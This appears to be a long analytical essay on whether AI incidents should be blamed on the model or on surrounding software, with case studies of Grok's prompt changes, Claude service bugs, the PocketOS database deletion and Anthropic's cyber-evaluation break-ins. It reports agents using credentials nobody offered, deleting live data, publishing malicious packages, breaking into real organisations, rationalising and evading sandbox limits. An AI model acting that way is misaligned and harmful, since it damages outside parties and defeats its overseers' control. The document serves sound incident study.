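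The AI Incident Database has better data for testing agreement. According to its *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, two annotators from Georgetown's CSET classify each incident independently, and the database publishes each annotator's labels under a separate heading. Anyone can therefore download the labels and calculate how often the annotators agree. The labels go through peer review before publication, so the result might overstate how often the annotators initially agreed.

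One of CSET's fields is close to a but-for test. It records whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked to the adverse outcome", with the answers yes, no and maybe. The answer is "yes" only if the harm might not have occurred had the technology acted differently. Agreement on this field would show how consistently people can judge whether an AI system was a cause at all. It would not show whether they can tell model failures from scaffolding failures, because the field treats the system as one piece of technology.

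Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) report that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the differences between CSET's annotators but did not eliminate them, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experience to the work. Their paper, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, draws on seven years of editing the database and on two of its optional label sets.

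Paeth and colleagues also distinguish information that an editor lacks from information that nobody can obtain. A company may know which model it was running even if a newspaper doesn't. But logs can be incomplete or destroyed, and then even the company can't reconstruct the event. They add that the answer to a but-for question can also be unobtainable. When nobody can know the answer, two coders who both choose "AI" have agreed on a guess. A "cannot tell" label would be more accurate, and a good reliability study would check whether coders agree on when to use it.

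### Finding the cause in a complete log

Coders in aviation and healthcare have much more evidence than coders of AI incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that formal reporting systems in those two fields collect extensive data on accidents and near misses, which investigators use to find root causes. An aviation investigator applying HFACS to a crash can consult flight recorders, maintenance files and interviews, whereas someone coding an AI incident may have only three news articles.

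The nearest equivalent for AI agents is a complete log of a failed task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark that Du and Chen cite when arguing against reading logs alone. It contains failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together to answer difficult questions. One agent might browse the web, for example, while another handles files. The benchmark's task is to name the agent responsible for the failure and the step at which it made the decisive error.

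They define a decisive error with a but-for test. For agent *i* acting at step *t*:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if the original run fails but would succeed with that step corrected, and 0 otherwise

When a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause. This is a convention, because correcting a later one would also have made the run succeed. Splitting the 29 shared points equally between model and scaffold in the invented company's table is a similar convention.

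Even experts with the full log found this difficult. Three of them spent about 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed these until they agreed. Often several agents had made mistakes, and deciding which was the most serious was partly subjective. The experts also had to distinguish an agent's mistakes from problems in its environment. When a browsing agent failed to find a fact, for example, an expert had to visit the same websites to check whether the fact was there.

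Language models did much worse. Zhang and colleagues tried giving a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. On a hand-built system with long logs, no method found the right step more than 8.77% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. These tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

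The best overall scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the agent is a strictly coarser task, because an agent may act many times and a program can pick the wrong step but still get the agent right. In a system with a single agent, naming the agent is always correct but gives an engineer no information. The label "AI" on a record in an incident database is often uninformative for the same reason.

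More evidence greatly improves attribution. The TraceElephant benchmark, introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), includes what each agent received as well as what it produced. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% in attribution when a method can see these full records instead of the outputs alone. It isolates the same effect by presenting one failed run in several versions that share the same correct answer and differ only in the evidence. Public incident records usually contain less than even the poorer logs in these tests.

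The answer keys may also be wrong. In the 2025 benchmark, experts judged from the logs whether correcting a step would have made the run succeed, so a program's score measures agreement with their consensus. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes such step-level labels as costly and often ambiguous. If the experts are wrong about what a corrected run would have done, a program that found the true cause would lose a point.

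Researchers can avoid this problem by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) uses a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose creators inserted one controlled error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures, from 15 kinds of agent software, in which the decisive step is known. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (November 2026) states the general principle in its title. However, a planted error gives each failure one clear cause, while a natural failure may have several weak causes, or one that no researcher thought to plant.

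These benchmarks go further than any study of incident databases because they test whether the answer is right as well as whether coders agree. But finding the right agent or step doesn't establish whether the model or the scaffold failed. In the automatically built systems that Zhang and colleagues used, every agent ran on the same version of GPT-4o. The agents differed in their names, prompts, tools and place in the conversation, all of which belong to the scaffold. Blaming the browsing agent therefore identifies a role, but the mistake might have come from a weakness of GPT-4o that would appear in any role, or from a prompt that would have misled any model. Researchers could distinguish these causes only by rerunning the system with a different model or a different prompt.

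The planted-error method could be adapted to test incident coding. Researchers could cause some failures by breaking the scaffold and others by substituting a model with a known bad habit, then rerun each case to confirm that the change caused the failure. Journalists would write up the results without being told which failures were which, and coders would label the articles. Researchers could then measure the labels' reliability by comparing coders with each other, and their validity by comparing the labels with their own notes on what they had changed.

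## Cases where blame on the model was mistaken or disputed

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best way to check a report is to compare it with a second account of the same event from someone with better evidence than the first reporters had. Every case below has such an account. The cases involve well-known products whose makers or customers chose to publish an explanation, so they can show what kinds of mistake occur but not how often.

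According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), chatbot users adjust their requests to the answers they get, and may come to see a behaviour as inherent in the model when a system prompt produced it. Companies can make the opposite mistake. After finding a faulty prompt, a company may clear the model of blame without checking whether another model would have done the same thing with that prompt.

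### Grok's prompt in February and May 2025

In February 2025, users of X noticed a new line in the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, instructing it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The cause was easy to find because xAI let the public read these prompts. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had made it without asking anyone. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

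The May episode, in which Grok kept bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa, took longer to explain. Wired's early report, one of 22 attached to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072*, described an apparent glitch. Fortune (2025) asked Grok, which replied that an "instruction I received from my creators at xAI" had "conflicted with my core design". On the evening of 15 May, xAI announced that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. 404 Media had published *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) before the announcement, and later added xAI's explanation at the top.

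Grok's own answer was closer to xAI's explanation than "glitch" was. A chatbot can sometimes report its instructions correctly because they are part of the text it receives, but it can't look up its "core design" in the same way. Grok's statements about its own behavior were also not reliable in general. Two months later, according to a CNBC report in the same database, it falsely denied having praised Hitler.

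Grok's outbursts came within hours of the change, and xAI ended them by reversing it. This is strong evidence that they would not have happened without the new text. But the model may also have been at fault. Grok raised the subject even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, which could mean that the wording was very broad or that Grok applied it too widely. xAI could have helped settle this by publishing the text or testing it on another model, but its statement included neither the text nor such a test.

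xAI also admitted a failure of supervision. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the change had circumvented its review process, and that it would add checks. An employee had changed the prompt without approval only three months earlier, so the weak review process is probably a more useful finding than either employee's conduct. In July, a group of lawmakers asked xAI which checks it had actually introduced, in a letter published as Senator Hickenlooper's office's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

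The database entries reflect only part of what was later reported. The AI Incident Database's description of the May episode leaves out the prompt change, which appears only in the attached reports. Its machine-assigned labels are "human" and "intentional", in line with later headlines about a rogue employee. The OECD's *Grok AI chatbot spreads false white genocide claims and Holocaust denial* (2025) still calls the episode an "AI glitch" and describes Grok as malfunctioning. Depending on the database, a reader could conclude that someone caused the episode deliberately or that the software broke.

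### Three explanations for Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Three explanations followed within days.

Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated. He thus put much of the blame on users, although excessive compliance is also a weakness in a model. PolitiFact pointed instead to Grok's training material and its published instructions. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

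xAI gave the third explanation late on 11 July. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company had updated some code upstream of Grok at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. For the next 16 hours, that code gave Grok a set of old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. xAI presented this as a code error, but the code did its damage by putting text in front of the model, so the case resembles the one in May more than it first appears.

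xAI searched for the harmful lines by ablation, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changed. It identified three lines: a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply "just like a human". According to xAI, these lines made Grok go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

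Ablation is the right kind of evidence for a scaffold cause, so it makes xAI's explanation more credible than the two earlier ones, although the company didn't publish how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line. However, ablation can't support xAI's other claim, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This is true only in the sense that the update didn't change the model. To show that the model didn't contribute, xAI would have had to test a different model with the same three lines and the same threads.

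There is some reason to think the model contributed in July. The May instruction concerned the subject that Grok then kept raising, but none of the three July lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a developer might tell any chatty assistant to sound human. xAI wrote that the lines had steered Grok to "ignore its core values" for the sake of an engaging reply, and some models may be much harder to steer that way than others.

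The three explanations are also compatible, since a hateful post, an instruction to match its tone and a model that complied too readily could each have been necessary for the same reply. User manipulation is the weakest general explanation of the three, because Grok posted some of its Nazi references without any prompting.

xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without its editorial instructions. The Decoder reports that this version answered a set of political questions much more neutrally than the public one, so the instructions seem to have caused much of the public version's political slant. The comparison didn't cover Grok's antisemitic posts.

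The AI Incident Database has 34 reports on the July episode, under *Incident 1146*. Its description ends with xAI announcing new content filters and doesn't give xAI's explanation, which is in an attached New York Times article. The entity and intent labels are "AI" and "unintentional", the reverse of those for May, although xAI traced both episodes to text in Grok's instructions. The difference in intent is defensible, since nobody seems to have wanted the old instructions back, but the difference in entity would mislead a reader who took it to mean that a different part of the system failed.

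### A model cause with a prompt repair

Another Grok case from the same week shows the opposite pattern. Musk had just replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4. On 11 July, Willison described in *Grok* (2025) how the new model sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. He reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt by asking for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. After the events of February, an instruction to defer to Musk would have been an obvious possible cause.

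xAI gave a different reason, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. When someone asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was made by xAI and could find out what the company or Musk had said. xAI thus located the cause in the model's own reasoning. It then repaired the problem by editing the prompt. Anyone who inferred the cause from the repair would have named the wrong part. Willison's replication confirms that the searches happened, but it doesn't independently confirm xAI's reason for them.

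The statement also covered a second fault. When asked for its surname, Grok 4, which had none, searched the web and found a viral meme in which it called itself MechaHitler. The web content it found helped cause this fault, and the earlier incident had probably helped create that content.

### Claude's servers in August and September 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Some accused the company of deliberately degrading the models, which it denied (Willison, 2025). Anthropic later traced the complaints to the infrastructure that ran the models.

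It got there in stages, which the company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), preserves with dates. On 9 September Anthropic announced that it had found and fixed two bugs, one affecting Sonnet 4 and the other affecting Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. It was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. On 12 September it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second bug. The full postmortem, on 17 September, described three bugs, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises:

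- A routing error handled some requests wrongly. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4.
- A wrong setting on one type of server corrupted the text as the model generated it. This affected Opus 4 and 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

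Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and each bug had different symptoms on different machines. The company wrote that this produced "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". From outside, the model itself seemed to have become erratic.

These bugs were in the software that carries out the model's calculations, so they do not fit neatly into either the model or the scaffold category. Anthropic had not retrained the models, and although the scaffold is the nearest category, an operator could have checked every prompt, tool and permission in their own scaffold and found nothing wrong.

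Bugs like these can also distort the tests that investigators use to find a cause. Suppose a researcher had compared Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.1 on 30 August, using the same scaffold and tasks. The corruption bug was still affecting Sonnet 4 but no longer affected Opus 4.1, so the researcher would have blamed the models for a difference that came partly from the servers. If someone had rerun the tests in October, failures from August might not have recurred, which would have made the original reports look like bad luck or bad prompting.

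The correction is fairly convincing. Anthropic could inspect the servers, named specific dates and faults, and publicly revised its list as it learned more. But outsiders can't fully check its statement that the problems users reported were due to infrastructure bugs "alone". Users complain about chatbots in ordinary months too, so some of August's complaints were probably unrelated to the bugs.

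### Claude Code in spring 2026

From early March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, reported that Claude had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from ordinary variation, and neither its staff's use nor its tests reproduced the problem. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, Anthropic attributed the problem to three changes to the product.

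| Change | Reason for it | What went wrong | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: Claude Code set the model to reason at medium effort instead of high by default | Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen | Users noticed weaker answers | 7 April |
| 26 March: the software deleted old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | To make resumed sessions faster and cheaper | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it was doing things | 10 April |
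| 16 April: the system prompt limited the length of Claude's messages | The new Opus 4.7 was wordy | Coding quality fell | 20 April |

The evidence for a scaffold cause is stronger here than in any of the Grok cases. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. For the third change, Anthropic also removed lines of the system prompt and reran its tests on two models. In one test, the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The harm was therefore not specific to one model, though two successive models from one company are a narrow sample.

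Willison (2026) concluded that "the models themselves were not to blame", and the changes in March and April were indeed not to the models. But Anthropic made two of the three changes to compensate for its models' habits of thinking too long and writing too much. One of the two was a prompt tuned for Opus 4.7 that also went to older models and made their coding worse. Anthropic now plans to restrict such changes to the model they are meant for. To avoid similar problems, developers may need to examine the training that produced a habit as well as the prompt meant to suppress it.

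The deleted-reasoning bug shows how hard a scaffold fault can be to find. The change passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. Investigators needed more than a week to confirm the cause, even with access to the source code. A reporter or database editor who had only the users' complaints would have had almost no chance of finding it.

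Neither Claude episode fits easily into an incident database, because a month of poorer answers includes no single harmful event to record. Anthropic's own pages are the main record of what went wrong.

### The PocketOS deletion

Blame is still disputed in the case of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using the AI coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of the system meant for testing). The agent hit a problem with its login credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. This deleted the live database and the backups, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

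The first Tom's Hardware headline described the Claude-powered tool as going "rogue". In his own account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and left the model's responsibility for a later article. He wrote that he had created the token only to manage web domains, and that Railway had never warned him that the token could also delete data.

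Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He conceded that Railway's API carried out deletions at once, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them, and that the company's sign-up flow for tokens made those with the broadest access the easiest to create. But he also wrote, and Crane agrees, that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" although nobody had told it to delete anything.

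Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab listed narrower ones, including tokens limited to one project or one environment. Both may have a point, because the stored tokens on Abdelwahab's list differ in how much of an account they cover, not in what they allow. A narrower token for PocketOS's live domains might therefore still have been able to delete its live data.

| Part | What might have prevented the deletion or its effects | Evidence |
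|---|---|---|
| Model | A model that reported the credential problem and stopped | Both sides say the agent chose to delete, but neither reports trying another model |
| Scaffold | A confirmation step in Cursor before any destructive action | Crane says that Cursor advertised such safeguards and that they failed |
| Environment | A delay on deletions at Railway | Railway has since added one |
| Operator | A token kept out of the agent's reach, and backups stored elsewhere | Crane says he didn't know what the token could do |

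The evidence is strongest for the environment's role. Another Railway customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days earlier. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The thread doesn't establish whether a person, a script or an agent requested that deletion. This hardly matters for judging Railway's design, because anyone who made the same mistake would have lost the volume.

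The case against the model relies heavily on what Crane called its confession. Asked why it had acted, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken every principle it was given. Futurism rightly warned that an account based on an AI's self-diagnosis isn't wholly reliable. The wording of the rule that the agent quoted against itself also weakens the confession. It forbids destructive *git* commands, which act on a project's stored code, and so doesn't cover deleting a volume at a hosting company. Crane may have had other, broader rules in place. If not, the agent violated the rule's intent but not its wording, and the gap in the instructions was part of the problem, as well as the model's judgement.

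Even without the confession, there is still reason to suspect the model. Both companies say the agent met an obstacle, searched for a credential that nobody had offered it, and used it for something drastic. Repairing Railway's interface limits the damage from such behaviour but doesn't make it rarer. Only reruns with other models could show whether Opus 4.6 was unusually prone to it, so neither Railway's repair nor Crane's argument that he had paid for the best model available settles the question.

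Press accounts also introduced errors. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Jacobs writes that the failure began with a decision to let the agent operate with production-level access. Crane says the agent was working in staging and came across the access by itself. If he is right, his company was careless with a token but did not knowingly give the agent control of live data.

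Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly stated that Cursor "is operated by Anthropic". Anysphere makes Cursor, and Anthropic supplies one of the models that can run in it. The error makes the cause harder to identify because it treats the company that trained the model and the company that built the scaffold as the same. Anysphere could add a missing confirmation step without changing the model, while Anthropic could retrain the model but not add the step. When Tom's Hardware published a follow-up that week, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), it had seen no statement from either company.

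According to the follow-up, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, from copies that the deletion had made appear unavailable. The incident was therefore a serious outage that left small businesses with days of manual work, but not the permanent loss of three months of bookings that Crane had feared.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic separately, names the model, and describes the broad token, the recovery and Railway's repair. But it labels the cause "AI", as the database also did for Replit. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" and omits the token and Railway. It still reports "significant data loss" despite the recovery, and it files PocketOS, which serves car-rental firms, under real estate.

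## A case where blame on the test setup was revised to include the model

Anthropic investigated a group of its own incidents with the kind of tests that the PocketOS dispute lacked, and within six weeks it had changed its published explanation because of the results.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched the logs of its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. Among 141,006 runs, it found six in which a Claude model had entered real systems, belonging to three organisations in total. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, gave the first explanation. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet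 access, and set no limits on where it could search. But the machines had a live internet connection because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It mistook a real company for a fictional one of nearly the same name and entered its database | It recognised that the company was real but carried on |
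| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package in the public registry of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| An internal research model | It lost contact with its target, looked elsewhere and broke into a real company's system | It recognised that the company was real and stopped |

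Anthropic called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the prompt had led Claude, "arguably reasonably", to take real systems for simulated ones. It was encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped without being told to. But Anthropic also wrote in the July account that how far Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

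By 31 August, Anthropic had shifted its emphasis. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. Anthropic's full assessment, published on 9 September, calls these faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Anthropic also conceded that in July it had made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

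### What the models wrote and what they could recognise

Anthropic relied mainly on the reasoning that each model wrote before it acted. At action 81 of 1,881, Mythos 5 wrote that the package registry's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that uploading the package to the real registry would be an attack and not acceptable, but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. From then on, it treated almost everything as part of the exercise. By Anthropic's count, its reasoning described the incoming evidence as simulated in 72% of cases, did not address whether it was real in 27%, and clearly recognised a sign of the real internet in about 1%.

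The other models went wrong in different ways. The research model spent about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that the model was inside a sealed replica of it. Opus 4.7 wrote that the company was real but attacked it anyway, because it assumed that a company with the right name that was reachable from the exercise must be part of the exercise.

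Reading a log alone can't distinguish an honest mistake from a lean towards the convenient answer. Anthropic therefore showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from its log (the text returned after each action), one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. For the research model, Anthropic used only the evidence from when it was deliberating. Fresh copies judged 66% of that evidence to be real, while the model itself had judged 31% to be real at the time.

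These results show that the models could recognise the evidence, but they are weaker proof of bias than the gap between 1% and 79% suggests. The fresh copies had not read the prompt's false statement about internet access, which gives anyone who trusts it a sound reason to interpret the same evidence differently. Anthropic also asked the copies directly whether each output was real, whereas the original model had to raise the question itself. Some of the gap may therefore come from the prompt, which is part of the scaffold.

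Follow-up questions answer part of this objection. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 log at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the malicious package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and it was near zero when the package went out. The prompt stayed the same throughout while evidence that the internet was real grew, so the prompt can't explain the decline. The figure later jumped to about 40%, just after the software condensed the log into a summary to save space, so the answers also depended on what the summary kept.

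Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that no operator would read, and in 13% otherwise. When the model admitted a small chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or did less in 7%.

The answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it was authorised to access the company's system, but when Anthropic asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had. The research model always admitted at least some bias, but only when the question described that bias. A model that tends to agree with its questioner could give both answers without revealing why it had acted as it did.

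### Replaying the logs with altered evidence

Anthropic also used resampling, which doesn't rely on a model's account of itself.

| Model and starting point | What Anthropic changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the package | Nothing | Went outside the exercise in about 45% of replays |
| | Added signs that the systems were real | Still about 45% |
| | Added a line stating that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
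| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | Nothing | Acted against the company in 69% |
| | Added a record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| | Added a notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of them only reading data |
| | Added an operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model, on losing its target | Allowed it to abandon a broken task without penalty | Gave up within four turns every time |

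The second row is the strongest evidence against July's explanation. If Mythos 5 went ahead only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often. With the added signs, the share of replays in which it wrote that the systems might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but it acted just as before. This is not quite decisive, because Mythos 5 may have mentioned the possibility without taking it seriously. When Anthropic then asked about real-world impact, acknowledgements rose only from 10% to 17%, with overlapping margins of error.

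Opus 4.7 already thought the company was real, so further proof did not change its behavior. It did stop when clearly told that the action was not permitted.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop with an instruction. A message restating the limits of the exercise halted it in 90% of replays if the message came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% if three turns of the model's own activity came in between. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents.

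Replays begin in the middle of a log that already contains bad behaviour, and the model may partly be continuing that behaviour. They can show what would have changed the next few steps, but not whether a better prompt would have prevented the incident from the start. Language models also graded most of the results, so differences between conditions are more trustworthy than any single rate.

### The research model's decision to stop

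Resampling also weakened the most encouraging part of the July account, that the research model had stopped when it recognised a real company. Anthropic put the model back at that point and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of replays.

The evidence did affect the model's behavior. The model never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always backed off when Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real. Without that statement, it seldom concluded that the target was real. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But whatever kept it going through one set of ten might also have kept it going through the next, in which case it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't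 know which is closer to the truth.

In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. It based this on one run for each of the two newer models, and the result of one of those runs now looks like luck. The September assessment also rates the research model as about as capable as Mythos 5, so the contrast between them was never good evidence that more capable models show more restraint.

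### Evidence from inside the models

Anthropic also examined the models' activations, the internal numbers that a network computes as it produces text. One tool translates activations into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the tool produced text suggesting that the environment was real. A second tool measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. It found traces of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched set.

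With the research model, the first tool detected stable signs of rationalisation in ten of 210 answers in which the model said it would never attack a real target but continued with the task. It detected no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. Anthropic reported no comparable result for Opus 4.7.

These findings add little. The translation tool's output can contain invented details, and Anthropic gave no comparison rate for the 44 actions. A phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe an answer in which the model gives its reasons for continuing. Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive, and its diagnosis does not depend on them.

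### Other models in the same position

All these tests compare a model with itself, so Anthropic also compared different models in the same kind of situation. It built simulated exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

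The gap is too wide to be chance, so something about Mythos 5 made it more dangerous in this setting. It is much less clear that Claude models have been getting safer. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 21% and 22% of runs, fewer than the two newest models did. In a separate test on ordinary coding tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get past its sandbox limits in 59% of runs, but Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70%. The newest models did better on that test, with Opus 5 trying in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. The test results also cast some doubt on Anthropic's view that such behaviour is unlikely outside cyberattack exercises.

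The absolute rates mean little, because the program running the exercises tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right that the setting was artificial. In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had correctly written that the systems, or at least the people it met there, were fake.

Better evidence comes from AISI's July exercise, in which Mythos 5 acted against real people. A misconfiguration can't explain that case, because AISI had opened the internet connection deliberately, which was its standard practice at the time according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run with up to 16 added pieces of information indicating that the volunteer under attack was a real person unconnected to the exercise. Mythos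 5 increasingly agreed with this when asked, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every replay. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% or less for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This supports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 is unusual, although the two teams shared their findings as they worked. The newer Claude models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason.

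### Two causes of the same break-ins

The July account was more incomplete than false. Without an internet connection in the exercises, no outside organisation would have been harmed, and Anthropic still held this view in September. The connection was therefore a necessary cause, and Mythos 5's disposition was very probably another. Anthropic reran several models from the point where Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package. On the next turn, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, while Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 held back in all of them. This result covers only one turn of a run, but a model that kept refusing would never have published the package.

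The mistake in July was to present the two causes as alternatives. Calling an event "closer to" one kind of failure than another implies that the more the setup is to blame, the less the model is. As in the invented company's table, either repair might have prevented the same harm, so evidence that the connection was at fault did not show that the model was blameless.

The September tests also strengthened parts of the July diagnosis. An operator's note was enough to stop Opus 4.7, and permission to give up kept the research model from looking beyond its lost target. Both are repairs to the scaffold. A fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, points even more strongly to faults in the scaffold. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the exercise, but the abort command didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured its software.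 The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, in which it also broke into an outsider's machine. A working abort command might have been the most useful repair for that run.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic found no single root cause in training for the model's behavior. Its classifiers flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% near the end. If training had directly rewarded such reasoning, the rate should have risen.

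Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, some of them impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the second version's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that "likely did contribute" to the model's unusual misalignment.

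The supporting experiment started two branches from the same half-trained model, which averaged 5.2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better. A branch trained on more of these tasks scored 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1, which suggests the tasks help. But the better branch apparently used a broader set of tasks than the early set Anthropic had left out, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the early set would have had.

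Biased reasoning alone also can't explain why Mythos 5 stood out. Opus 4.7 scored slightly worse on the same scale, yet it did severe harm in about a quarter as many of the simulated exercises. Mythos 5 may have been more reckless, or better at carrying out a plan. The AISI scenarios give some support to the second explanation, because Opus 4.8's stated reasons for not completing an attack were often practical obstacles rather than moral objections.

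### Wider searches, outside review and later accounts

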